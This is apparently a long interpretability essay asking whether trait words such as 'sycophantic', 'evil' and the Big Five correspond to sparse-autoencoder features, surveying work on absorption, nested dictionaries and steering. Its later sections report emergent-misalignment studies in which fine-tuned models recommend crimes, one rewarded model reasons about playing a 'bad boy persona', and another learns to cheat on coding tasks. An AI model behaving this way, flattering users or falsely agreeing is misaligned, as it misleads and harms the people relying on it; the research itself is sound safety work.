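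In Leask and colleagues' second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger one's rose from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller dictionary is incomplete in Leask and colleagues' sense, because the activations contain information for which it has no feature. The lack of an honesty feature in a small dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent honesty.

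The other 879 features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary. Some were finer versions of a single old feature, as in the base64 case, but others resembled several old features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The nine features add no information, but they lower the sparsity penalty.

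### Taking "Einstein" apart

If larger dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break their features down further. Leask and colleagues tried this with meta-SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the directions in another dictionary instead of on a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and about four meta-SAE features were active for each direction. The meta-SAE split the direction for "Einstein" into features for scientist, Germany, famous person, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

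Leask and colleagues then tested whether these breakdowns made sense by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asking it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that features are often not atomic, meaning they can be divided into simpler parts that people can still interpret.

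This doesn't show that the parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of its breakdowns are odd, such as one for "rugby" that includes references to Ireland and one for the Android operating system that includes Californian cities. Somebody also chose the meta-SAE's size and sparsity setting. If the "sycophantic praise" direction broke down into "praise" and "addressing the user", we would have learned a simpler way to describe that direction, but not that sycophancy is two traits.

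### A general feature with gaps

A dictionary can also mislead when it still has a general feature but that feature fails to activate where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this failure using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known.

One feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a narrower feature was active instead. The model still had the information that "short" starts with S. When the researchers switched off the narrower feature, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer made a significant difference. The narrower feature had been representing the first letter of "short" in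 place of the general one, which the researchers call feature absorption. They found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

The sparsity penalty explains why training would favour this. Let p be the direction for a general property and c the direction for a narrower property that is present only when the general one is. Suppose both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so we can write them as p = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). Text with both properties then has the activation (1, 1).

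With separate features for p and c, each has to be active at strength 1, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Now replace the feature for c with one that points along p + c. Scaled to length 1, its direction is about (0.71, 0.71), and at strength 1.41 it reproduces (1, 1) by itself:

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (1, 1)

| Properties in the text | Activation | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with a combined feature |
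|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| p only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| p and c | (1, 1) | 2 | about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two features and reconstruct everything perfectly, but the one with the combined feature has a lower penalty whenever c is present. It never has to represent c alone, because c never occurs alone. The penalty is lower only if the general feature stays inactive on (1, 1). The encoder can easily keep it inactive by using the row (1, −1), which gives the general feature a score of 1 on the activation (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). The general feature then represents "p, unless c". Chanin and colleagues' proof leaves the length of the directions free, so the penalty can fall from 2 to 1. If the length is fixed, the penalty still falls, but by less.

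Suppose that the model represents flattery in general as p, and that c is whatever distinguishes flattery about the user's writing. Training would then favour one feature for flattery about writing and another for flattery about anything else, and the two would never be active together. A researcher could switch off the feature that seems to be general flattery and find that the model still flatters users about their essays. This would look like good evidence that the model has two separate kinds of flattery and no general one, even though it represents general flattery as p.

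The general feature can weaken even when the narrower property sometimes occurs without the general one. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues where this happened 5% of the time, the general feature stayed active when both properties were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. Traits are more likely to resemble this case than that of the word "short", which always starts with "s".

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a stronger result from the same kind of objective. In a dictionary that minimises it, no feature can be active only when another feature is. A "labrador" feature therefore can't coexist with a "dog" feature that covers every dog. Either "dog" splits into breeds or it comes to mean "dogs of the other breeds". Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 dictionary and found none that violated this condition.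 So when a dictionary has narrow features for a trait but no general one, we can't infer that the model lacks a general one, because the objective would have excluded it from the dictionary anyway.

In practice, however, training may not reach that minimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Alexis D. (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, some nested inside others. None merged the nested features, but none recovered all the true features either. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly using directions mostly far from the true ones, with about ten times too many features active. The arithmetic shows what the penalty favours, but researchers still have to check for absorption in the dictionary they use.

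### Dictionaries built from general to specific

Since the training objective causes absorption, researchers have tried changing it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations using only its own features. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five dictionaries, the smallest containing the first 2,048 features and the largest containing all 65,536.

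This penalizes gaps in the general feature. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for p but not for c. Its best reconstruction of (1, 1) is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the feature for p stayed inactive, the error would be 2. The general feature therefore remains active, and a later feature only has to add c.

With about 40 features active per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, accounting for 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

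Bussmann and colleagues also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features had features for the separate names as well as a general feature that was still active on them. If flattery works like this, much of its apparent division might disappear in a nested dictionary.

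But nesting also introduces a bias, because it pushes the early features to be general whether or not the model represents the things they cover as a single property. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the nested dictionary recovered the hierarchy and an ordinary one did not. This is good evidence that nesting can preserve a general property that exists, but much weaker evidence that every general feature in a nested dictionary corresponds to such a property.

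Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, make the hierarchy explicit by assigning each narrower feature to a parent and letting it activate only when the parent does. Their dictionaries are about as good as nested ones at avoiding splitting and absorption. They also found that earlier methods for identifying parents were unreliable, because one feature can be active whenever another is even if the two are unrelated. In one case, the supposed child responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", while the supposed parent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and happened to be weakly active on the political words too. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features to point towards the narrower concept, although some pairs in their own dictionaries still fail this test. A broad feature that is active during every kind of flattery may likewise be tracking something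 else, such as politeness, or may not match any concept we can name.

### Checking whether a division belongs to the model

A division that comes from the model should persist when researchers train dictionaries of other sizes. If separate features for flattery and false agreement appear in dictionaries of 4,000, 16,000 and 130,000 features, the choice of size didn't produce the division. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. They also found that some general features got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered. For one of these, a feature for words starting with "a", the dip vanished when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time. They suspect that features split mainly because the limit on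 how many can be active at once is too strict.

That is the best evidence against treating dictionaries as arbitrary, though it comes from models that turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. These models don't talk to users, so they have no tendency to flatter them. Dorrell also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about very large dictionaries, arguing that they keep splitting features until each one covers a single line of data. The two may disagree because they study different objectives. Dorrell studies a penalty on total activity, which combining two features always reduces. Peng and colleagues limit how many features can be active, and once the limit leaves room for both the general feature and the narrow one, combining them gains little.

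It also helps to repeat the training at the same size with a different random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap in 96 smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, where a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. Together, however, these unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. A trait whose features change from seed to seed might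 still have its own stable region that each run divides differently.

A division that appears in every run could still come from the method, because every run could contain the same distortion. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of a sparse autoencoder didn't get rid of absorption. So researchers should also steer the model with each part of the division and see whether the effects differ. If flattery and false agreement are separate in the model, subtracting the direction for flattery should reduce flattery and leave false agreement mostly unchanged.

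For this test, subtracting a direction is better than switching off a feature. In the flattery example, switching off the general feature doesn't change praise for essays, because the feature is already inactive there. Subtracting the direction p turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which removes the general flattery from essays too and shows what the two kinds share. Comparing the features' directions without steering can miss this shared part. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main feature usually did.

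A failure to steer is harder to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that a model may arrange a concept along a curved surface, with each feature covering one patch. Pushing along a single feature then moves the activation off the surface, so the model may respond badly or hardly at all even though it uses the concept.

Researchers can also look for the same division without a dictionary, by computing a difference in means for each behaviour. This method has no sparsity penalty, so absorption cannot arise. In our example, comparing flattery about essays with plain comments on essays would give the direction (1, 1), and other flattery would give (1, 0). The cosine similarity between these is about 0.71, which suggests a large shared part, whereas two unrelated behaviours should give directions nearly at right angles. Unlike a dictionary, this method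 depends on how somebody chose and labelled the examples, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone. The division between flattery and false agreement passes both this test and the steering test, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two directions from labelled examples and could steer each behaviour separately.

Defenders of trait words need these checks as much as eliminativists do. A small dictionary can lump separate things together, and a nested one favours broad features by design, so finding a single feature labelled "sycophantic praise" doesn't prove that the term names a real unit. An eliminativist might find five features in one dictionary and a defender might find one in another, both from the same model. We can't tell from either count how many kinds of sycophancy the model has.

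## How many features stand behind one trait word

The clearest evidence that one trait word can cover separate behaviours comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who separated flattery from false agreement without using a feature dictionary. They also compared both behaviours with genuine agreement.

### Flattery, false agreement and genuine agreement

If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model can give the right answer but outputs 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user believes the answer is 6 and the model outputs 6, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, and it can accompany a right or wrong answer.

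A model that shares the user's mistake can look sycophantic when it agrees, so the researchers counted a model as knowing an answer only if it passed two tests. In response to a neutral question, it had to give the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign that answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next-best one. Praise has no correct answer to compare it with, so they deliberately made it excessive. For example, they had the user introduce himself as a maths professor at Caltech, so that calling him brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be insincere.

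The study used nine sets of simple questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, cities and Spanish vocabulary, and varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles (about 0.07), though they moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The cosine similarity between the direction for praise and each of the agreement directions stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

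English speakers distinguish giving in from agreeing, and the later layers have separate directions for the two, even though the answers can look the same. Nobody thinks it is sycophantic to agree that 18 − 12 is 6, so "sycophantic" applies to only one of these kinds of agreement and fits the model rather well here. But the word also covers both false agreement and praise, which the model separates.

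Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the steered behaviour, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | False agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

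These figures are weaker evidence about the two kinds of agreement than they seem, since a single direction for agreeing with the user could have produced the same pattern. Because of the knowledge test, the unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers steered false agreement upwards, when genuine agreement had no room to rise, and steered genuine agreement downwards, when false agreement had almost no room to fall. Each kind could therefore have appeared to move separately even if one direction controlled both.

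The result for praise doesn't have this problem, because false agreement had plenty of room to rise. If flattery and false agreement shared a direction, steering towards praise should have increased false agreement, but in the two Qwen models false agreement hardly changed. The separation is less clean in Llama, where another behaviour moved by 7.9 points, though that is only a fifth of the effect on praise.

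A harder test, with 2,451 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, such as what lies beneath Denver airport, gives better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates could rise. Steering towards false agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. The effects are small, but a single direction for agreement should have raised both rates each time.

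The evidence on praise comes only from artificial examples, in which the researchers added compliments to answers. They included controls, so "terribly effective" counted as praise and "perfectly adequate" did not. Still, they tested steering by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are", which is very different from flattering someone about a business plan. They acknowledge that a natural test of praise would be stronger evidence.

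Sycophancy might also divide into more general traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggest that it could arise from several combinations, such as high extraversion with low conscientiousness. So far they have only compared the directions for these traits in small models. The direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion but also related to the one for honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty. This is odd because, in the personality model they use, people who flatter others to get what they want score low on honesty-humility. They have not yet steered models with these combinations, so the similarities could easily reflect a shared tone in the example texts.

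### The parts of an "evil" direction

Vennemeyer and colleagues chose in advance which behaviours to separate, but training a dictionary doesn't require that choice. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary for two models, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Most of its 131,072 features have a direction in each model.

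To check that the dictionary matched up the two models properly, they tried to translate the directions for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" from Llama into Qwen. They found these directions with Runjin Chen and colleagues' 2025 version of the difference in means, in which the model is instructed either to show a trait or to avoid it. No feature came very close to any of the three directions, with the highest cosine similarity being 0.38 for "sycophantic", 0.35 for "evil" and 0.26 for "hallucinating".

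Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. The closest feature therefore accounts for about 14% of the "sycophantic" direction, 12% of "evil" and 7% of "hallucinating". The cosines are well above chance, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's, would have a cosine of only about 0.07. But they are far below 0.8, the threshold that Jiralerspong and Bricken used on artificial data to decide whether a feature had recovered a known concept.

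It is tempting to conclude that each trait has many parts. If a trait direction were the sum of seven equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine with each would be

1/√7 ≈ 0.38

which is the figure for "sycophantic". But suppose instead that the model has a single feature for sycophancy, and that the trait direction has also picked up accidental differences between the two sets of replies, such as length or enthusiasm. If these are at right angles to the feature and together 2.4 times as large, the cosine is

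1/√(1 + 2.4²) ≈ 0.38

The cosine is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to count the trait's parts. The trait may not even have features of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's personas largely share the same circuitry, and that trait directions only adjust this circuitry.

The features that make up a direction are more informative than the highest cosine. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the "evil" direction combined features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompting, which means trying to trick a model into misbehaving. A feature for theatrical prose appeared for both "evil" and "hallucinating". Violence and manipulation are plausible parts of evil that most people would have listed without looking inside a model. The features for adversarial prompting and theatrical prose may well come from the method, because an instruction to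 be evil resembles an adversarial prompt, and a model playing a villain is likely to write theatrically. If so, a count of the features in this direction would include some that belong to the role-play.

To translate a trait, Jiralerspong and Bricken took the ten shared features closest to its direction in Llama and averaged their directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. Steering Qwen with the averaged direction for "sycophantic" made it behave much as Llama did under the original direction. The ten features together were enough to produce similar behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that all ten were needed.

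### Four human kinds of evil

A direction with a low cosine with a trait's direction can still have a strong effect on that trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They described a character called Alex as either malicious or harmless, and had each version continue stories such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. The difference in means gave a usable direction for "evil" within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest trait directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but early directions could steer the finished model. A feature with a cosine of 0.35 might therefore be enough by itself to make a model act maliciously.

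Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the "evil" outputs using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories of human evil: harm done as a means to something else, out of wounded pride, in the belief that a moral ideal justifies it, or for enjoyment (sadism). Harm from wounded pride or idealism was rare throughout, partly because of the prompts. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, and it also grew in a second model, Apertus-8B.

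The labels show that an "evil" direction averages over a mixture, and that this mixture changes during training. They are not evidence that "evil" has four parts inside the model, because the four categories came from Baumeister. GPT-4o sorted texts into these categories, and the researchers computed a single direction from all the texts. If they had used a theory of six kinds of evil, they might have found six. To show a division inside the model, they would have to compute a direction for each kind and steer with it, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy.

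Another of their results is consistent with "evil" being more unified. They elicited "evil" through character descriptions, dialogues and narratives, derived a direction from each format, and tested each direction on all three. Eight of the nine combinations had a statistically significant effect. The direction from narratives raised the "evil" score in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, more than the 18.8 points from the direction derived from dialogues. However, the directions would also work across formats if each format had produced a similar mixture of separate kinds of evil.

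### One feature for each of the Big Five

The Big Five are the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a feature for each trait that they could use to steer the model.

They used a standard questionnaire that divides each trait into six facets. Conscientiousness, for example, includes order, dutifulness and self-discipline. For each trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but the narrator reacts like someone high in the trait in one and like someone low in it in the other. In a pair for conscientiousness, a boss needs a project finished by the end of the day, and the narrator either organises the work or procrastinates.

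The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 high-trait texts and 31 of the 500 low-trait ones. After the texts were thoroughly reworded, the counts were 349 and 20. The contrast was weakest for openness, at 234 and 102. The researchers then asked the model for advice in everyday situations and counted how often it picked the option typical of someone high in the trait. For extraversion, it did so 45% of the time without steering, 66% with positive steering and 40% with negative steering. For openness, the rate hardly changed, at 52.1% without steering, 54.4% with positive steering and 51.6% with negative steering.

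The search could find only features that cover several facets, so this result does not rule out that broad trait words divide by facet. To qualify, a feature had to be active in at least 100 of the 500 texts of one kind, and in at least 80 more texts of that kind than of the other. Each facet supplied only about 83 pairs, so a feature active only on dutiful reactions could not qualify, even if it was active on all of them.

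The finding is still informative, because a difference of 316 texts for conscientiousness means that the feature must distinguish high from low in at least four of the six facets. The model therefore seems to have something shared across facets such as order and dutifulness, whether or not it also has a separate feature for each.

The second stage of selection was lenient. The researchers steered with each candidate on six questions, one per facet, and kept it if the answers to even one question shifted clearly in line with the trait. This stage was still useful, because activity alone can be misleading. One candidate for conscientiousness was active in 88% of high-trait texts and 10% of low-trait ones, but steering with it changed almost nothing. Three psychologists judged 723 candidates and accepted only 138, or about 28 per trait. Many of these could be the same thing appearing at different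 layers, so 28 is not a count of a trait's parts either. But the single feature reported for each trait was chosen from a larger pool.

It is also unclear whether the chosen feature represents conscientiousness specifically. In nearly every text where it was active, one of its strongest activations was on a full stop. It probably reflects something about the clause that has just ended rather than the full stop itself, since the low-trait sentences end with full stops too. But the conscientious reactions are also more competent and admirable, even when reworded, so the feature may represent those qualities instead. Compared with negative steering, positive steering improved the model's scores on teamwork and responsibility, but also on optimism and on trust, which the questionnaire lists under agreeableness.

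*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that the feature is broader than the trait. Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variance in the directions for 385 traits, although reaching 90% took 21 dimensions. A feature that followed one of the two leading dimensions could distinguish high from low levels of many traits at once.

A search that starts from Big Five contrasts is also likely to return five results. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of finding directions for the same traits. Only the method that used each trait's scores produced five directions with little overlap. The other method looked for the direction of greatest variation without using the scores. Its directions for different traits tended to line up, and they appeared to contain no information about the traits.

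### Steering with sets of features

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steered the same DeepSeek model with several features at a time. They ranked the features in one layer's dictionary by how much each one differed between prompts asking for a trait and prompts asking for its opposite. They then searched for the number of features and the steering strength that best expressed the trait without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test too much.

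Extraversion needed the fewest features, with nine added and four subtracted. Conscientiousness needed 18 added and 21 subtracted. The best setting for openness added 25, the most that Courtis and Hu's initial search covered. They suggest that extraversion is concentrated in a few features while openness is spread over many.

Zhang and colleagues steered conscientiousness with one feature, while Courtis and Hu used 39. These results are compatible, because one feature can be enough to shift a trait even if 39 shift it more effectively. The 39 features need not all be parts of conscientiousness, because adding features from the ranked list brings researchers closer to reproducing the whole difference between the two sets of prompts, including anything accidental in it. The best number of features also depends on the dictionary and on how the researchers weigh the trait against general performance.

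The figure for openness is especially doubtful. Human judges recognised the steered text as higher in the trait in 98% of trials for conscientiousness, but only 30% for openness. On Courtis and Hu's measure of similarity to reference texts, text steered away from openness scored as more open than text steered towards it. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models are already so open that a further increase is hard to notice. That may be part of the explanation, but in Zhang and colleagues' test the unsteered model picked the more open option only about half the time, so its openness could still have increased.

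The word "openness" might instead correspond to several features. Its facets include fantasy, feelings, appreciation of art and new ideas. The feature that Zhang and colleagues chose was most active on words such as "unconventional", "norms", "traditional" and "novel", so it seems to concern convention and novelty. Its difference of 132 texts could come from just two of the six facets. Changing a feature like this could leave a model's interest in art or feelings largely unchanged.

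### What might make a word divide

The experiments don't establish that "sycophantic" divides into separate features and "conscientious" does not, because they grouped their examples differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled two sycophantic behaviours separately and found two directions, while Zhang and colleagues pooled six facets of conscientiousness and found a feature that covers most of them. Researchers can also steer sycophancy along a single direction if they pool the examples. A fair comparison would require computing separate directions for order and dutifulness, two of the facets of conscientiousness, and testing whether steering one changes the other.

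The number of features behind a trait word also depends on the layer. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in the early layers and separated only later. The five features Zhang and colleagues chose all come from layers 6 to 13, in the first half of the model. Conscientiousness could have one broad feature at layer 7 and several narrower ones at layer 25. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because praise was separate from both kinds of agreement at every layer.

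There may still be a difference between the words. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by looking at which descriptions of people tend to go together. People described as organised are often also described as dutiful, and a model trained on human writing could use a shared feature to predict both. "Sycophantic" instead groups flattery with false agreement because both can come from a wish to please, but the two acts have little else in common, and a writer can easily describe one without the other. On this hypothesis, a word is more likely to split into several features if it groups behaviours by motive than if it groups behaviours that usually occur together.

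"Evil" would then be a good word to split, since cruelty for pleasure and harm for an ideal have little in common beyond the harm. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring how often pairs of behaviours occur together in a model's training text. Behaviours that occur together more often should have more similar directions, and steering one should affect the other more.

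## Features that run across several trait words

If "evil" turned out to cover two separate things, cruelty and fanaticism, we could still use it for both together, and most of what we had said with it would still be true. This doesn't work when a feature belongs under more than one word, as the hypothetical feature for endorsing false claims belongs under both "sycophantic" and "dishonest". Weakening that feature would make the model both less sycophantic and less dishonest, and no regrouping of features would give each word its own separate set.

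Churchland complained that the alchemists' categories cut across the real divisions among substances. A feature that cuts across trait words in the same way would be the mismatch that best supports eliminating them. But overlap is common and often harmless. A library can sort the same books by language or by subject, and neither way is mistaken. Trait words also overlap with one another. Someone who praises a bad essay to please its author is being both sycophantic and dishonest, so a feature for such praise would fall under both words because the act does. To count against the vocabulary, a feature would have to join kinds of conduct that people wouldn't expect to find together, and it would have to explain the model's behavior better than the trait words do.

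### Harmful behaviour from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. "Writes insecure code" describes what the model learned and "evil" describes how it then behaved, but neither phrase explains how the training led to the behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that everyday descriptions miss part of what training changes inside a model, and they looked for features that would explain the connection.

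"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" shows that training a model on wrong answers in one field, and not only on bad code, can make it malicious in others. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to some 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out malicious replies. When a user wanted ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers stayed harmless.

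To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of the model. They measured how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after the bad training, and steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. For the most promising, they raised the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. They identified the ten features that most strongly made GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting these features made the misaligned copies behave better.

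| Rank by rise in activity | Label | Text that activates the feature most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic persona | toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| 31 | sarcasm and satire | sarcasm in reported speech |
| 55 | sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| 89 | sarcastic advice | satire that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| 249 | understatement | stories that play down what happens in them |
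| 269 | scathing review | snarky reviews |
| 274 | conflict in fiction | fan fiction about many different franchises |
| 340 | "what not to do" | sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| 401 | miscellaneous fiction | narrative text of mixed genres |
| 573 | first-person narrative | reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

The ten labels describe genre and voice as much as character. Four concern fiction, and others concern reviews and first-person prose. None names cruelty, greed or dishonesty, which are probably the first tendencies people would guess lie behind malicious conduct, though "toxic" comes close and "sarcastic" is a word we apply to people. The feature for theatrical prose found in the directions for both "evil" and "hallucinating" also describes a style of writing.

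Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. To predict text, a model has to learn the way many kinds of speakers talk, including villains and satirists. When developers then train it to give bad car advice, one easy way for training to produce such answers is to make the model sound more like speakers who give bad advice. Those speakers also do things like recommend crimes, so the model starts doing them too. Some evidence comes from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" or a character called "AntiGPT".

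The labels probably make the list look stranger than it is, though, because they describe only what each feature responds to, not what it adds to the output. The "conflict in fiction" feature most strongly promotes output tokens such as "punish", "creepy" and "sinister", and the "first-person narrative" feature most strongly promotes tokens such as "relish" and "pervers". Labels based on output might have been much closer to words for character.

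### Which behaviours each feature changes

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a wider set of prompts to score different kinds of misbehaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature increased factual errors. Among the retrained models, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any retrained model's mixture of misbehaviours.

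This is weaker evidence than it seems that features cut across trait words. People already know that villains can be well informed, so they would not expect recommending crimes and getting facts wrong to always occur together. The features divide "misaligned", but that is a researchers' umbrella term that nobody would mistake for a single trait. We would also see no match between models and single features if each model had several features active at once. Models trained on obviously wrong advice did show more activity in two of the sarcasm features, and they gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice instead showed more activity in the understatement feature.

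A sarcastic friend who says that driving without brakes is a great idea isn't lying, because she expects us to see that she doesn't mean it. We use her intention to tell sarcasm from dishonesty, and both from ignorance. But a patient who asks a model about a drug gets a wrong answer in all three cases, and a grader who marks the answer can't tell them apart. If a sarcasm feature is behind some of a model's false statements, "dishonest" may be the wrong word for them, even though they are false and harmful. We can state this risk of misdescription in ordinary words, since we already have the word "sarcastic".

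Other results from the same experiments point towards something unified. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some of this was expected, because Wang and colleagues had picked the feature partly for its rise in misaligned models. However, when they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, even though those models still scored zero for misalignment. It also rose in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems, which likewise scored zero on the main test.

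The different kinds of misbehaviour also decreased together. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all of the misalignment on the main test. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it is unrelated to code. On the wider set of prompts, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, though some didn't return fully to their original level. It is useful to have one word for behaviours that appear and disappear together, and "malicious" is a reasonable candidate. The toxic persona feature can't be all that the word would cover, because it doesn't produce the factual errors. It may be good evidence of the trait without being the trait itself.

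### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights. They trained two copies of each model on the same field, one on harmful answers and one on good answers. This made their comparison cleaner by cancelling out any change that came from the field itself. The harmful training made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and the field.

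Some single features had effects at least as large. The most effective one in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62% of answers misaligned. It responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules, and especially to those that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. The most effective feature in Gemma 2 9B, which Vetter and colleagues labelled "prescriptive gender morality", reached 35%. In Llama 3.1 8B a feature for propagandistic praise reached 25%, and in Qwen 2.5 7B one for Machiavellian strategy reached 16%.

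These labels depend more on our vocabulary than those of Wang and colleagues do. Vetter and colleagues first read descriptions of the features, then chose about 30 per model that seemed related to jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm, so they would have missed an effective feature with an innocent-looking description. Of the 126 features they chose, 25 made a model misaligned. To check that steering alone didn't cause this, they also steered three of the models with 50 randomly chosen features each, and these hardly ever produced coherent misaligned answers.

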